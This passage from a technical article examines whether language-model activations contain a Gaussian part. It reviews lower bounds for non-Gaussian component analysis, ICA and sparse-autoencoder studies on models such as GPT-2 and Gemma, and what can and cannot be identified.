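Exhaustive search would need on the order of 1,000 samples in each case. The table illustrates the growth rate but is not a guarantee for this value of p, because the theorem applies only when p is very large compared with m. For the uniform source, the earlier estimate for K gives about 1.4 million samples, close to the figure in the table.

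The blurred sources are mixtures of three and four Gaussians, so the same difficulty applies to learning Gaussian mixtures in high dimensions. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) transfers the bound to estimating a mean when some data points go missing selectively, and gives an algorithm whose sample size nearly matches the bound as the dimension grows.

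### Polynomial threshold tests

A polynomial threshold test computes a polynomial of all the data and compares the result with a threshold. Earlier bounds covered only low-degree polynomials whose average differs between the two cases by more than their typical fluctuation. But a threshold test can work without such a difference, since a few extreme values of the polynomial may inflate its fluctuation even when the other values clearly separate the two cases.

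Diakonikolas, Kane and their coauthors proved the first bound for all low-degree threshold tests in November 2025. If m is even and the sample is smaller than p^((1/4 − c)m), a test's probability of a positive result differs by at most 0.11 between the two cases. A test can do better only if the degree of its polynomial grows at least as a power of p, and a general polynomial of that degree is impractical to compute.

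The exponent is about m/4, roughly half that for statistical queries. The difference is real, because the paper also constructs a distribution A that a threshold test can detect with about p^(m/4) samples. The squared length of a Gaussian point is about p, with fluctuations of about √(2p). On rare occasions, A takes a value somewhat larger than p^(1/4), which makes the point noticeably too long. With p = 10,000, a coordinate of 30 adds 900 to the squared length, more than six times the usual fluctuation of 141. The test looks for such points without searching for v. For m = 8 and the same p, it needs about 10⁸ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas p^((m+1)/2) is 10¹⁸.

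### Exceptions and limits

Lattice methods can do far better for some discrete sources, because they use the exact values of individual data points. Suppose the three-valued source is not blurred, so that v·x is always −√3, 0 or √3. Any p + 1 data points in p dimensions satisfy a linear relation

c₁x₁ + … + cₚ₊₁xₚ₊₁ = 0

and we can compute the coefficients. Taking the dot product with v and dividing by √3 gives

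c₁k₁ + … + cₚ₊₁kₚ₊₁ = 0

where every kᵢ is −1, 0 or 1. Coefficients from random data almost never satisfy any other relation with such small integers. The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, can find this one in polynomial time. Once we know the integers, we can solve the equations v·xᵢ = √3kᵢ for v, up to sign.

With p = 1,000, this takes 1,001 data points instead of a billion. However, the method needs the data to a precision far beyond ordinary computer arithmetic. The noise along v must also be exponentially small in p, so even slight blurring of the source makes the method fail. Statistical query bounds do not cover it because they apply to algorithms that must tolerate a small error in each answer, and such errors would destroy the exact relation the method uses.

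The bounds therefore rule out only particular kinds of efficient algorithm. They also concern only sources whose low moments match a Gaussian's. For any fixed m, the required sample size is still polynomial in p. A source with non-zero skewness or excess kurtosis is much easier to find than the last row of the table suggests.

The bounds also assume that the hidden direction is random and that we know nothing else about it. If labelled examples or an earlier experiment suggest a candidate direction, we only have to test one projection. If the candidate is correct, a histogram of a few hundred projected points would clearly show the clusters of the lightly blurred three-valued source, even in 1,000 dimensions.

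## Why directions in language-model activations look Gaussian

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, each activation has 768 numbers. The activations of many tokens at one layer form a dataset that we can whiten, project and search for sources. Most directions in this dataset can look nearly Gaussian, but the same is true of many high-dimensional datasets that have no Gaussian part.

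### Activations as a linear mixture

Most of today's language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. An activation is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a small neural network called an MLP processes each token separately. Each neuron in the MLP adds a fixed direction multiplied by the neuron's current value, so the MLP's output has the form a₁s₁ + … + aₖsₖ, where the sources sᵢ are the neurons' values.

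These sources fit the assumptions of ICA poorly. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each layer, or 36,864 in total, for only 768 dimensions, and their values depend on one another. Many researchers instead look for directions that correspond to concepts, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has dimensions. The columns of the mixing matrix can then be identifiable even though no linear projection isolates a single source. Concepts also tend to occur together, as banks and money do, so their values are unlikely to be fully independent. A linear mixture of independent sources is therefore only an approximation here, and ICA can return directions even when the approximation is poor.

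### Histograms, projections and the joint distribution

People who call activations Gaussian can mean very different things. The simplest plot puts all 768 coordinates of all tokens into one histogram. Its shape depends on how the coordinates differ from each other as well as on how each one varies across tokens. If each coordinate had a fixed value across tokens, and these 768 values followed a bell curve, the pooled histogram would look Gaussian even though the activations never changed. The pooled histogram can also be far from Gaussian when every coordinate is Gaussian. If 767 coordinates have standard deviation 1 and the last has standard deviation 10, the histogram has excess kurtosis 30.

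A second kind of plot shows the distribution of u·x across tokens for a single direction u. This quantity is also used in the Cramér test, which applies when the sources are independent.

The theorems about the Gaussian part concern the joint distribution of all the coordinates, which no single plot can show. In the earlier parabola example, one projection was exactly Gaussian but still belonged to the non-Gaussian subspace. In *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, Dümbgen and Zerial (2011) warn against concluding that data are jointly Gaussian because several projections look Gaussian.

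### A random direction averages over many sources

Suppose that an activation is a whitened mixture of 768 independent sources, each with excess kurtosis 30, which is ten times that of a Laplace source. A reading direction with weights w₁, …, w₇₆₈ gives a projection with excess kurtosis

30(w₁⁴ + … + w₇₆₈⁴)

For a random direction of length 1 in d dimensions, each wⱼ⁴ averages 3/(d(d + 2)), so the sum of all d terms averages 3/(d + 2). The expected excess kurtosis is therefore 30 × 3/770 = 90/770, or about 0.12. Nearly every direction gives a value between 0.10 and 0.14.

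None of these sources is Gaussian, so no projection is exactly Gaussian. But a sample would need about 7,000 independent tokens for an excess kurtosis of 0.12 to be two standard errors from zero.

We can notice a source only by projecting the activations onto a direction fairly close to the source's. If the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.5, the projection has an excess kurtosis of about 1.9. At a cosine of 0.25, the excess kurtosis is about 0.2, which is hard to distinguish from the background.

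The result depends on how rare and how numerous the sources are. A source that equals 1 on a fraction p of tokens and 0 on the rest has excess kurtosis

1/(p(1 − p)) − 6

which is about 995 for a source that is active on one token in a thousand. With 768 such sources, a random direction would have an excess kurtosis of about 3.9 and would not look Gaussian. With 16,000 of them spread evenly over the same 768 dimensions, the value falls to about 0.19. Having more sources than dimensions therefore makes random directions look more Gaussian.

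### When most projections are Gaussian

Random directions can look Gaussian even if there are no independent sources at all. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian under suitable conditions, and Dümbgen and Zerial later showed that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. If we scale the data so that the average squared length is d, the conditions for large d are:

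- Nearly all data vectors have a squared length close to d.
- Two data vectors chosen at random are nearly perpendicular, meaning that their dot product is small compared with d.

If we choose a direction u at random, the projection u·x of a fixed data vector x is nearly Gaussian, with a variance that depends only on the length of x. If two data vectors are perpendicular, their projections onto u are also nearly independent. So the projections of many mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length onto one random direction resemble independent draws from a single Gaussian.

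In *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012) projected the 1,001 corners of a 1,000-dimensional simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron, onto a random plane. The resulting plot is hard to tell apart from one of 1,001 draws from a two-dimensional Gaussian. They also tried images of handwritten digits, word counts from news articles and recordings of speech. Most random projections looked like Gaussians or mixtures of Gaussians with different variances, while projections onto the leading principal components looked different. The main exception is data with well-separated clusters, because a typical random projection keeps the clusters apart.

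Before whitening, activations meet the second condition only loosely, because a few directions carry much of the variance. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained several models of GPT-2 Small's size and measured the participation ratio of their activations,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. This is 768 if all dimensions are equally strong and 1 if a single dimension has all the variance. In the middle layers it fell to about ten. The typical cosine between two centred activations is roughly one over the square root of this number, so about 0.32, compared with 0.04 for 768 equally strong dimensions.

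With only ten equally strong sources, each with excess kurtosis 30, a random direction would have an expected excess kurtosis of 30 × 3/12 = 7.5. The figure of 0.12 therefore applies to whitened activations, and unwhitened ones could look much less Gaussian.

### Vectors of different lengths

When the data vectors differ in length, a random projection mixes Gaussians of different variances, which gives it heavier tails than a single Gaussian. Suppose that the vectors point in uniformly random directions and that their length r varies independently of direction. For a fixed r, the projection u·x is nearly Gaussian with variance r²/d and fourth moment 3r⁴/d². Averaging over r and dividing the fourth moment by the squared variance gives an excess kurtosis of about

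3Var(r²) / E[r²]²

in every direction. If half the vectors have length 1 and half have length 2, this is 1.08. If one vector in a thousand is 30 times as long as the others, it is about 670, although the remaining 99.9% of the data look perfectly Gaussian.

Such data have the same distribution after any rotation, so there is no preferred basis for ICA to find. They also have no Gaussian part, because no projection is exactly Gaussian. The earlier example of two Gaussian sources whose variances rise and fall together has both properties.

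For whitened data, the length effect and the random-direction calculation are two views of the same fact. If we average the excess kurtosis over all directions, we get exactly

3E[|x|⁴]/(d(d + 2)) − 3

because the average of (u·x)⁴ over all directions u is 3|x|⁴/(d(d + 2)) for any vector x. The average depends only on the lengths of the data vectors. In the mixture of 768 sources, the lengths typically vary by about 10%, and the formula again gives 0.12. A mixture of independent sources and a rotationally symmetric cloud with the same lengths therefore have the same average excess kurtosis. Measuring random directions cannot distinguish them, however many directions we try.

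### The first histograms

In January 2023, two researchers published an online survey of the basic statistics of GPT-2 models. They plotted histograms of GPT-2 Medium's activations after the attention step in an early layer and a later one, and described the values as nearly Gaussian apart from a few extreme outliers. In GPT-2 Small, the outliers appeared in the same few coordinates across tokens and layers. The researchers attributed the nearly Gaussian shape to the central limit theorem, by which sums of many weakly dependent terms tend towards a Gaussian.

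Several readers questioned whether the tails are Gaussian. One had found in unpublished work that the density of activations usually falls off more like e^(−x) than e^(−x²), so a logistic distribution fits better. A logistic distribution looks much like a Gaussian in the middle but has excess kurtosis 1.2. The same reader expected random directions to be closer to Gaussian, and had often seen skewed or two-peaked distributions along the directions of neurons optimised for sparsity. Another reader found that exponential curves fitted some of the published plots well and Gaussian curves did not.

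A follow-up fitted many standard distributions to the activations of three GPT-2 models and three Pythia models. The logistic distribution and its close relatives fitted best in 85% of the Pythia cases. For GPT-2, a Student t distribution with few degrees of freedom, which has even heavier tails, fitted best in 37% of cases. The follow-up also found small secondary peaks on both sides of the main peak, which a single bell curve cannot produce.

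These histograms pool many coordinates. Pooling coordinates with different means or variances can produce heavy tails and extra peaks even if each coordinate is Gaussian, so the plots do not show whether any particular direction is Gaussian.

### ICA on a million activations

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) measured individual directions in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected the activations of a million tokens sampled at random from varied documents. They then divided each activation by its length (row normalisation), centred and whitened the data, and ran FastICA.

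Row normalisation helped FastICA converge. In GPT-2 Small, every component converged in only 2 of the 12 layers when activations kept their original lengths, and in 8 layers after normalisation. Liu and Han also accepted a layer if 95% of its components had converged, which raised these counts to 6 and 10. When a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. They kept the unconverged components but marked them as unstable.

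Some of the components that fail to converge could be Gaussian, because FastICA has no stable direction to find inside a Gaussian subspace. But a component can also fail to converge because several sources have similar scores or because a few extreme tokens dominate the estimate, so the failure alone does not show which cause is responsible.

Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of three kinds of directions on the same normalised activations. Projections onto 32,768 random directions per layer stayed close to Gaussian. The directions in public SAE dictionaries had clearly higher excess kurtosis, and the ICA directions had the highest. FastICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so the difference between ICA and random directions is expected. The difference between ICA and SAE directions depends partly on the measurement, because the directions in an SAE's dictionary are columns rather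 than reading directions. Projecting unwhitened data onto a column also picks up other sources, which can hide how non-Gaussian the intended source is.

Chance is a poor explanation for the ICA directions in GPT-2 Small. With a million Gaussian points in 768 dimensions, a direction that points straight at one data point gains an excess kurtosis of only about 0.6. The four GPT-2 components below have values of 23 or more:

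| What the component responds to | Tokens of context needed | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| The word "after" | 1.0 | 298 |
| Scientific citations | 2.0 | 33 |
| Language about video games | 3.2 | 31 |
| Repetition of an earlier section header | 7.7 | 23 |

The values near 30 are also why the random-direction calculation above used sources with that excess kurtosis.

To find out whether people can interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 converged ones at random from each model. An annotator read the texts that produced the strongest responses, proposed a label, and tested it on new sentences that should or should not activate the component. The annotator labeled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium and 7 with low, and found the other 8 unclear. A second annotator tested the 127 high-confidence labels on further sentences and judged 121 to be supported and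 6 partly supported. This check was not blind, because the second annotator knew the original labels. Liu and Han also left unconverged components and random directions out of the sample, so we cannot tell from it how often someone would find a convincing label for a direction that looks Gaussian.

The middle column of the table comes from a separate measurement. For each component, Liu and Han took the tokens with the strongest responses and ran the model again on each one, first alone and then with more and more of the text before it. They stopped when the component was again among the 15 strongest with the same sign, and recorded the number of tokens used, including the original one. They tried up to 11 tokens and averaged the results. Components with higher excess kurtosis needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models.

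Liu and Han treat this as a correlation, not proof of a cause, but the formula for on–off sources may explain it. A source that responds to one word is active on few tokens and has a high excess kurtosis. A source that tracks the topic or style of a passage may stay active over many tokens. The formula gives an excess kurtosis of 95 for a source active on 1% of tokens, about 5 at 10%, and zero at 21%, even though a source with only two values is far from Gaussian. Searching for high kurtosis therefore favours narrow sources over broad ones. The source at 21% would still be detectable from its skewness of about 1.4.

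### What residual connections preserve

Even if layers keep mixing their inputs, non-Gaussian structure need not all average out with depth. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, which studies the residual connection, the step that adds a layer's output to the activation it received.

Without this step, each new coordinate would be a mixture of many old ones. If the d old coordinates are independent and have equal excess kurtosis γ, and the mixing weights are about the same size, the new coordinate has excess kurtosis of about γ/d. For γ = 30 and d = 768, this is about 0.04.

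With a residual connection, the new coordinate is the old one plus such a mixture. Suppose that the old coordinate has variance 1 and that the mixture has random weights and variance m. For large d, the formula of Ji and colleagues reduces to an excess kurtosis of about

γ/(1 + m)²

For m = 0.5, a value of 30 falls only to about 13, because the old coordinate stays intact and the added mixture dilutes it without averaging it away.

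The formula still predicts a decrease at every step, so it can't by itself explain growing excess kurtosis. Ji and colleagues argue that AdamW, a standard training method, gradually destroys the even mixing because it adjusts each weight separately. Their proofs use a simplified version of AdamW and assume nearly independent coordinates, so they describe a plausible mechanism rather than the exact behaviour of a trained model.

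Ji and colleagues trained 24-layer models with 768-dimensional activations, some with residual connections and some without, and found a very large difference. After 50,000 training steps, the model with residual connections and AdamW had an excess kurtosis of 73,998 at layer 8, 40,527 at layer 16 and 553 at layer 22. For an on–off variable to match the layer 8 figure, it would need to be active about once in 74,000 values, which is equivalent to one of the 768 coordinates being active on about 1% of tokens. Using KL Shampoo instead of AdamW slowed the growth in kurtosis but did not prevent it.

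Ji and colleagues' model without residual connections, trained with KL Shampoo and specially chosen starting weights, had an excess kurtosis of only 0.26 at layer 16. They wanted to make activations easier to store with few bits, since extreme values cause large rounding errors. Before rounding, this model averaged 43.5% on eight reasoning benchmarks, compared with 45.2% for the best model with residual connections. A network can therefore perform almost as well with a Gaussian-looking activation histogram, so such a histogram does not mean that the activations carry little information.

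### Comparing activations with Gaussian surrogates

We can also test for Gaussianity by replacing the activations with surrogates, which are artificial Gaussian activations with the same mean and covariance. If the real activations were jointly Gaussian, nothing we compute from their distribution should change. Oskin made this comparison in August 2026 using two linear descriptions of a layer.

Let w(x) be the output that a layer adds to an activation x. One linear description of the layer is the matrix that best predicts w(x) from x by least squares, which is E[w(x)xᵀ]C⁻¹ for centred activations with covariance C. Another is the average slope of w, the matrix of its partial derivatives averaged over the activations. By Stein's lemma, the two matrices are equal if x is Gaussian. The original NGCA algorithm is also based on this lemma. Its vector β(h) is the difference between the two quantities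 for a single function h of whitened data.

The two matrices had a cosine similarity of 0.98 on the surrogates, close to the 1 that the lemma predicts, but 0.44 on real activations. The real activations are therefore far from jointly Gaussian, and in a way that affects the functions the model computes. Histograms and random projections cannot provide this kind of evidence.

However, we cannot tell from one number for a whole layer how many directions are responsible. A few strongly non-Gaussian directions could lower the similarity even if all the others were exactly Gaussian, and so could variation in length. The difference between the two matrices contains more information than their cosine. An MLP acts on each token separately, so its output for a token is a function of that token's activation alone. In whitened coordinates, and with unlimited data, every row of the difference for an MLP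 would lie in the non-Gaussian subspace, so the rank of the difference would be a lower bound on the dimension of that subspace.

### Does normalisation explain the disagreement about tails?

The early histograms and the measurements of Ji and colleagues used activations at their original lengths and showed heavy tails or extreme outliers. Liu and Han normalised the lengths and found random directions close to Gaussian. Normalisation may explain the difference, but none of these works compared the tails of the same directions on the same tokens before and after that step, so the explanation that follows is an inference.

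Normalisation probably explains part of the difference. If every vector in a whitened dataset had the same length, the average excess kurtosis over all directions would be −6/(d + 2), or about −0.008 for d = 768, regardless of the data's other properties. Liu and Han did not whiten the data before projecting them onto random directions, but a similar result holds without whitening. If vectors of equal length have mean zero, their fourth cumulant, averaged over all directions, is slightly negative for any covariance, so most random directions cannot have heavy tails. Real activations can have a sizeable mean, and subtracting it makes the lengths vary again, which loosens this constraint. Even so, the near-Gaussian random directions are partly a product of the normalisation and are weak evidence about the original activations.

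The choice of directions probably explains another part. The early histograms used the model's own coordinates, some of which have much larger values than the rest. Row normalisation cannot remove these differences, because it divides all of a token's coordinates by the same number. A random direction instead spreads its weight over all the coordinates.

Varying lengths cannot account for all the non-Gaussian structure, though. Liu and Han, on the *ICA Lens* website, take the success of row normalisation as a clue that useful structure lies in the directions of activations and not only in their lengths. Their labelled components support this. Some respond consistently to the word "after" or to scientific citations in sentences that the annotators wrote after choosing the labels. If whitened activations differed from a Gaussian only in their lengths, every basis would fit them equally well,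 and the axes that FastICA returned would reflect sampling noise and would not be expected to respond so consistently.

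## What can be said about a Gaussian-looking part of activation space

If part of a layer's activations is jointly Gaussian and independent of the rest, no method that uses only a collection of activations, without their order or any other information, can work out which directions inside that part belong to the original sources. This limit comes from the data distribution rather than the algorithm, so it applies to ICA, SAEs and any future method of this kind. Whether real activations have such a part is an open question.

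### Why a method can do no better than guess

After whitening, rotating the sources inside the Gaussian part does not change the distribution of the data, so a method returns each possible answer with the same probability whichever axes are the true ones. If the Gaussian part has g dimensions and its true axes are equally likely to point in any direction, the squared cosine between the direction a method returns and a given true axis averages exactly 1/g. For 100 dimensions this is 0.01, the same as for a direction picked without looking at the data.

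Real activations are unlikely to be exactly Gaussian in any direction, but very small departures have little effect on a method's output. Suppose that the probability of any event for a single activation differs by at most δ between the real distribution and one with an exact Gaussian part. For any method applied to n independent activations, the probability of any given output then differs by at most nδ. With a million activations and δ = 10⁻⁸, the difference is at most one percentage point.

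A method run on a Gaussian part still returns directions, but they come from its random starting point, chance patterns in the sample, or its prior, meaning the preferences built into its objective. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out some of these preferences for the standard SAE objective, which combines reconstruction error with a penalty on activity. Each SAE latent has its own column and a value that is zero or positive, so the best way to reconstruct a variable that takes both signs is with two latents whose columns are opposite. A single Gaussian coordinate would therefore appear as two "features", each active on up to half of all tokens. Dorrell also shows that widening the dictionary refines it until each ray of data has its own latent. In a whitened Gaussian part no ray is special, so a dictionary of limited size could arrange its columns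 in many equally good ways.

Standard scores do not show how much of a dictionary comes from its starting point. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some components frozen at random values or held close to them. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. One of the baselines was only partly random, because each column had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting vector but could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that vector.

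### Directions that change with the random seed

If the activations determined a dictionary, SAEs that differ only in their random seed would learn the same columns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports on 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents and kept only the 64 largest for each token. A latent counted as reappearing in another run if its column had a cosine of at least 0.7 with some column in that run. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. For an SAE with a sparsity penalty and a similar number of active latents, these shares were 81%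 and 0.3%, although it reconstructed the activations less well. Both kinds of SAE were trained on the same activations, so much of the instability depends on the objective.

The unstable latents had some structure in common across runs. A classifier trained to recognise unstable columns in one run did almost as well in another. The unstable columns of different runs also lay close to a common subspace, but this is weaker evidence, because the subspace had an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500 in a space of 768 dimensions, and two unrelated subspaces of that size would also overlap a great deal.

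To explain the pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 on–off features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but each feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This instability is not caused by the rotation ambiguity of Gaussian sources, though it looks similar. On–off features are not Gaussian, and if they are independent and no two columns are proportional, the data distribution determines all the columns. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of the features in the plane by clustering data points that had only one active unstable latent. The SAEs had missed directions that were present in the data, so unstable latents are not by themselves a sign of a Gaussian part.

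Some recurring latents respond to the same tokens across runs, rather than merely falling near some direction in a shared subspace. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. In Pythia-70m, a small open model, the median correlation between the values of matching latents was 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation. The share of stable latents again depended on the settings, at 64% for k = 64, 56% for k = 128 and 3% for k = 256. In both studies every run received the same data in the same order, so some of the agreement may come from peculiarities of the sample.

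### Is it noise?

A Gaussian-looking part of activation space could be noise, a blend of many sparse features, or dense information that the model uses. If it is noise, the undetermined directions do not matter. If it is a blend, more data or better dictionaries may still separate the features. If it is dense information that is also exactly Gaussian, finding its directions requires information beyond the activations.

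In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error of SAEs approaches a constant above zero as the dictionary grows. They suggested that activations might contain a component with denser structure, such as Gaussian noise. A language model computes its activations deterministically from the text, so "noise" here can only mean variation that doesn't affect later layers' computations.

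In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The linear map that best predicts the error vector from the activation explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. In middle layers, as the dictionary grew, the part of the error that the map could predict shrank, while the rest stayed about the same size. Extrapolating these trends suggests that some predictable error would remain even with very large dictionaries.

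Engels and colleagues added known amounts of Gaussian noise in tests with artificial activations. Noise in the activations produced mostly predictable error, while noise in the SAE's output produced mostly unpredictable error. The predictable error that remains at large widths is therefore the best evidence for a dense component, though that component could have any distribution. The model does not appear to ignore this error, since adding either kind of error back to the SAE's output improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of the error added. This result is an average over many directions, so it could hide a smaller component that the model does ignore.

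Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested SAEs on noise by giving Pythia models a fresh Gaussian vector in place of each token's usual starting vector. The SAEs reconstructed the resulting activations poorly, and automatic labels for their latents predicted activity barely better than chance. Activations from real text do not behave like this overall, even in models with random weights. Labels for latents from those random models often scored about as well as labels from trained models, so a good label is weak evidence that training produced the direction. Seed stability distinguished trained from random models better. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply.

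A network's layers may also remove Gaussian structure. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial Gaussian data and on sparse mixtures with the same mean and standard deviation. The SAEs needed far fewer active latents to reach the same accuracy on the sparse mixtures. Most of this difference disappeared after both datasets passed through a small random network, because the Gaussian data became much easier to describe sparsely.

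### Or many sparse features that nobody has separated?

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In one version, every feature was active on 0.625% of data points. If we ignore differences in feature strength, the formulas for on–off sources give an excess kurtosis of about 0.14 along a random direction in these data. Most projections would look close to Gaussian, yet a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. Three other types of SAE recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance.

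In a more realistic version, some features were active on several percent of data points and others on only a few in a million. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. They found mostly the frequent features. The rare features they missed could together look like a Gaussian background, although none of them is Gaussian.

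Real SAEs show a similar pattern. The predictable error that Engels and colleagues measured shrinks as dictionaries grow, which is expected if it contains features that smaller dictionaries lack. SAEs they trained on the predictable error also had somewhat more interpretable latents than SAEs trained on the rest of the error. Missing features explain the part of the predictable error that shrinks, but not the part that remains when the trend is extrapolated to larger dictionaries.

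### Or dense information that the model uses?

Many SAEs contain latents that are active on 10–50% of tokens, and researchers have disagreed about whether these are training artifacts. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents, which did not happen when they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents. Dense latents therefore depend on something in that subspace, rather than appearing regardless of the data the SAE is trained on.

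Most of the very dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite columns, as Dorrell's analysis predicts for a variable that takes both signs. Sun and colleagues linked some dense latents to a token's position in the text, some to parts of speech, and others to the first letter of the next word. They explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some of the rest combine several sparse features.

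Sun and colleagues also point out that the dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the model's own variables, because any linear combination of those variables reconstructs the activations equally well. For Gaussian variables, this is the rotation ambiguity. But they did not test whether the dense subspace is Gaussian, and frequent activation does not imply that it is. A token's position in a fixed window, for example, is dense but uniformly distributed.

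On this evidence, noise is the least likely explanation for most of the Gaussian-looking variation. Direct evidence supports two other explanations, unseparated sparse features and dense information, and a single subspace could contain both.

### Token order

The conditional result covers only unordered activations, but a language model produces them in sequence. The usual SAE objective sums a separate term for each token, so shuffling the tokens does not change it. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that using this objective amounts to assuming the latents at different tokens are independent.

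Real activations violate the assumption. In two language models, the main directions of up to 100 preceding activations explained as much as 80% of an activation's variance. Unrelated activations would also explain some of it, because a few directions carry much of the variance everywhere. The correlations between nearby tokens also changed with position in the text, which did not happen in artificial data with a constant time structure. Lubana and colleagues then built a method that uses earlier tokens to predict part of each activation and represents only the remaining part sparsely.

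AMUSE and SOBI can use correlation over time only if it differs between sources. Lubana and colleagues did not test whether it does inside a Gaussian-looking subspace. The sources' statistics can change with position, as long as the sources stay uncorrelated with one another at every lag, and these changes can even provide extra covariance matrices. Attention is a bigger problem because it can copy information from one direction at an earlier token into a different direction at a later one. This would correlate one source with later values of another, which would violate an assumption of both methods.

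### Labels, weights and interventions

A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a labelled property from activations. Labels can single out a direction because they let us observe the joint distribution of z and a label c, which usually changes under rotation even if z has a Gaussian distribution that does not. If c is centred, the vector E[cz] points along the one direction in which z is correlated with c. In g dimensions, a single label fixes only this direction, and the other g − 1 dimensions can still rotate. To find latents that track position, Sun and colleagues projected activations from 5,000 texts onto the latents' columns and correlated the results with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text.

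The model's weights provide information that does not depend on the activations. At the end of the network, an unembedding matrix turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. Some directions have very little effect on these scores. Sun and colleagues found that only 0.4% of the latents they examined at layer 25 read substantially from the ten weakest directions. Three quarters of those latents were dense, and these made up 40% of all the dense latents in that SAE.

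An intervention was needed to find out whether such latents are noise. When Sun and colleagues removed the variation along some of them, the model's uncertainty about the next token changed much more than it did for randomly chosen latents. For the strongest one, most of the effect disappeared when they held fixed the factor by which the model rescales its activations. That direction apparently controls how confident the model's predictions are by changing the activation's length.

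If changing z₁ affects the output, changing (z₁ + z₂)/√2 will usually affect it too, so an effect along one direction does not mean that direction is unique. To argue for a particular axis, one has to show that its effect is stronger or cleaner than the effects of other directions in the same subspace.

### Gaussian only within regions

Activations may also be Gaussian locally but not overall. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions, each with a centre μ and a Gaussian spread around it:

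x = μ + Wz + ε

Here z contains ten independent standard Gaussians, W has one column for each, and ε is Gaussian noise that is independent across coordinates. Models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions were fitted to 100 million activations from each of several layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some regions covered a single word in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as films.

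The rotation ambiguity also exists inside each region, so Shafran and colleagues treat each region's ten-dimensional subspace as meaningful, but not its individual axes. Ten Gaussians leave 45 free angles per region, so a model with 32,000 regions has 1.44 million. The regions' centres do not have this ambiguity. Moving activations towards them steered the models better than SAE features did in most settings.

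In this study, a language model described the texts at both ends of each axis for a sample of 600 regions, and it rarely chose the option "no pattern". But the axes had random starting values, and the fitted model gives no reason to prefer them to rotated ones. Evidently, people and language models can find patterns along directions that a method chose arbitrarily.

The activations as a whole are not Gaussian under this model, because they cluster around many centres. If the same sources appear in several regions with different variances, comparing the regions can determine the sources' axes, as comparing environments did earlier. If each region has its own unrelated sources, the rotation within each region remains undetermined.

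ICA mixture models also allow non-Gaussian sources within each region and give each region its own mixing matrix. In *Identifiability from Moments in Independent Component Analysis Mixture Models*, Semnani, Usevich and Robeva (2026) ask how many regions the moments of the pooled data can distinguish. In n dimensions, with n > d ≥ 5, moments up to order d determine the weights, mixing matrices and source moments of up to about nᵈ⁻²/d! regions. As usual, the ordering and scale of the sources remain undetermined. With moments up to order 3, the limit is about n/6 regions, and a finite number of alternative solutions may remain.

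For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, these formulas allow about 380 regions with third-order moments and about 100 million with fifth-order ones. But there are more than 500 trillion different fifth-order moments in that many dimensions, so the theorem does not provide a practical method. It also holds only for generic parameters, meaning all except a negligible set. The exceptions include regions with several Gaussian sources, because of the rotation ambiguity, and a case given by Semnani and colleagues in which at least two of the mixing matrices are upper triangular.

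### Testing a candidate subspace

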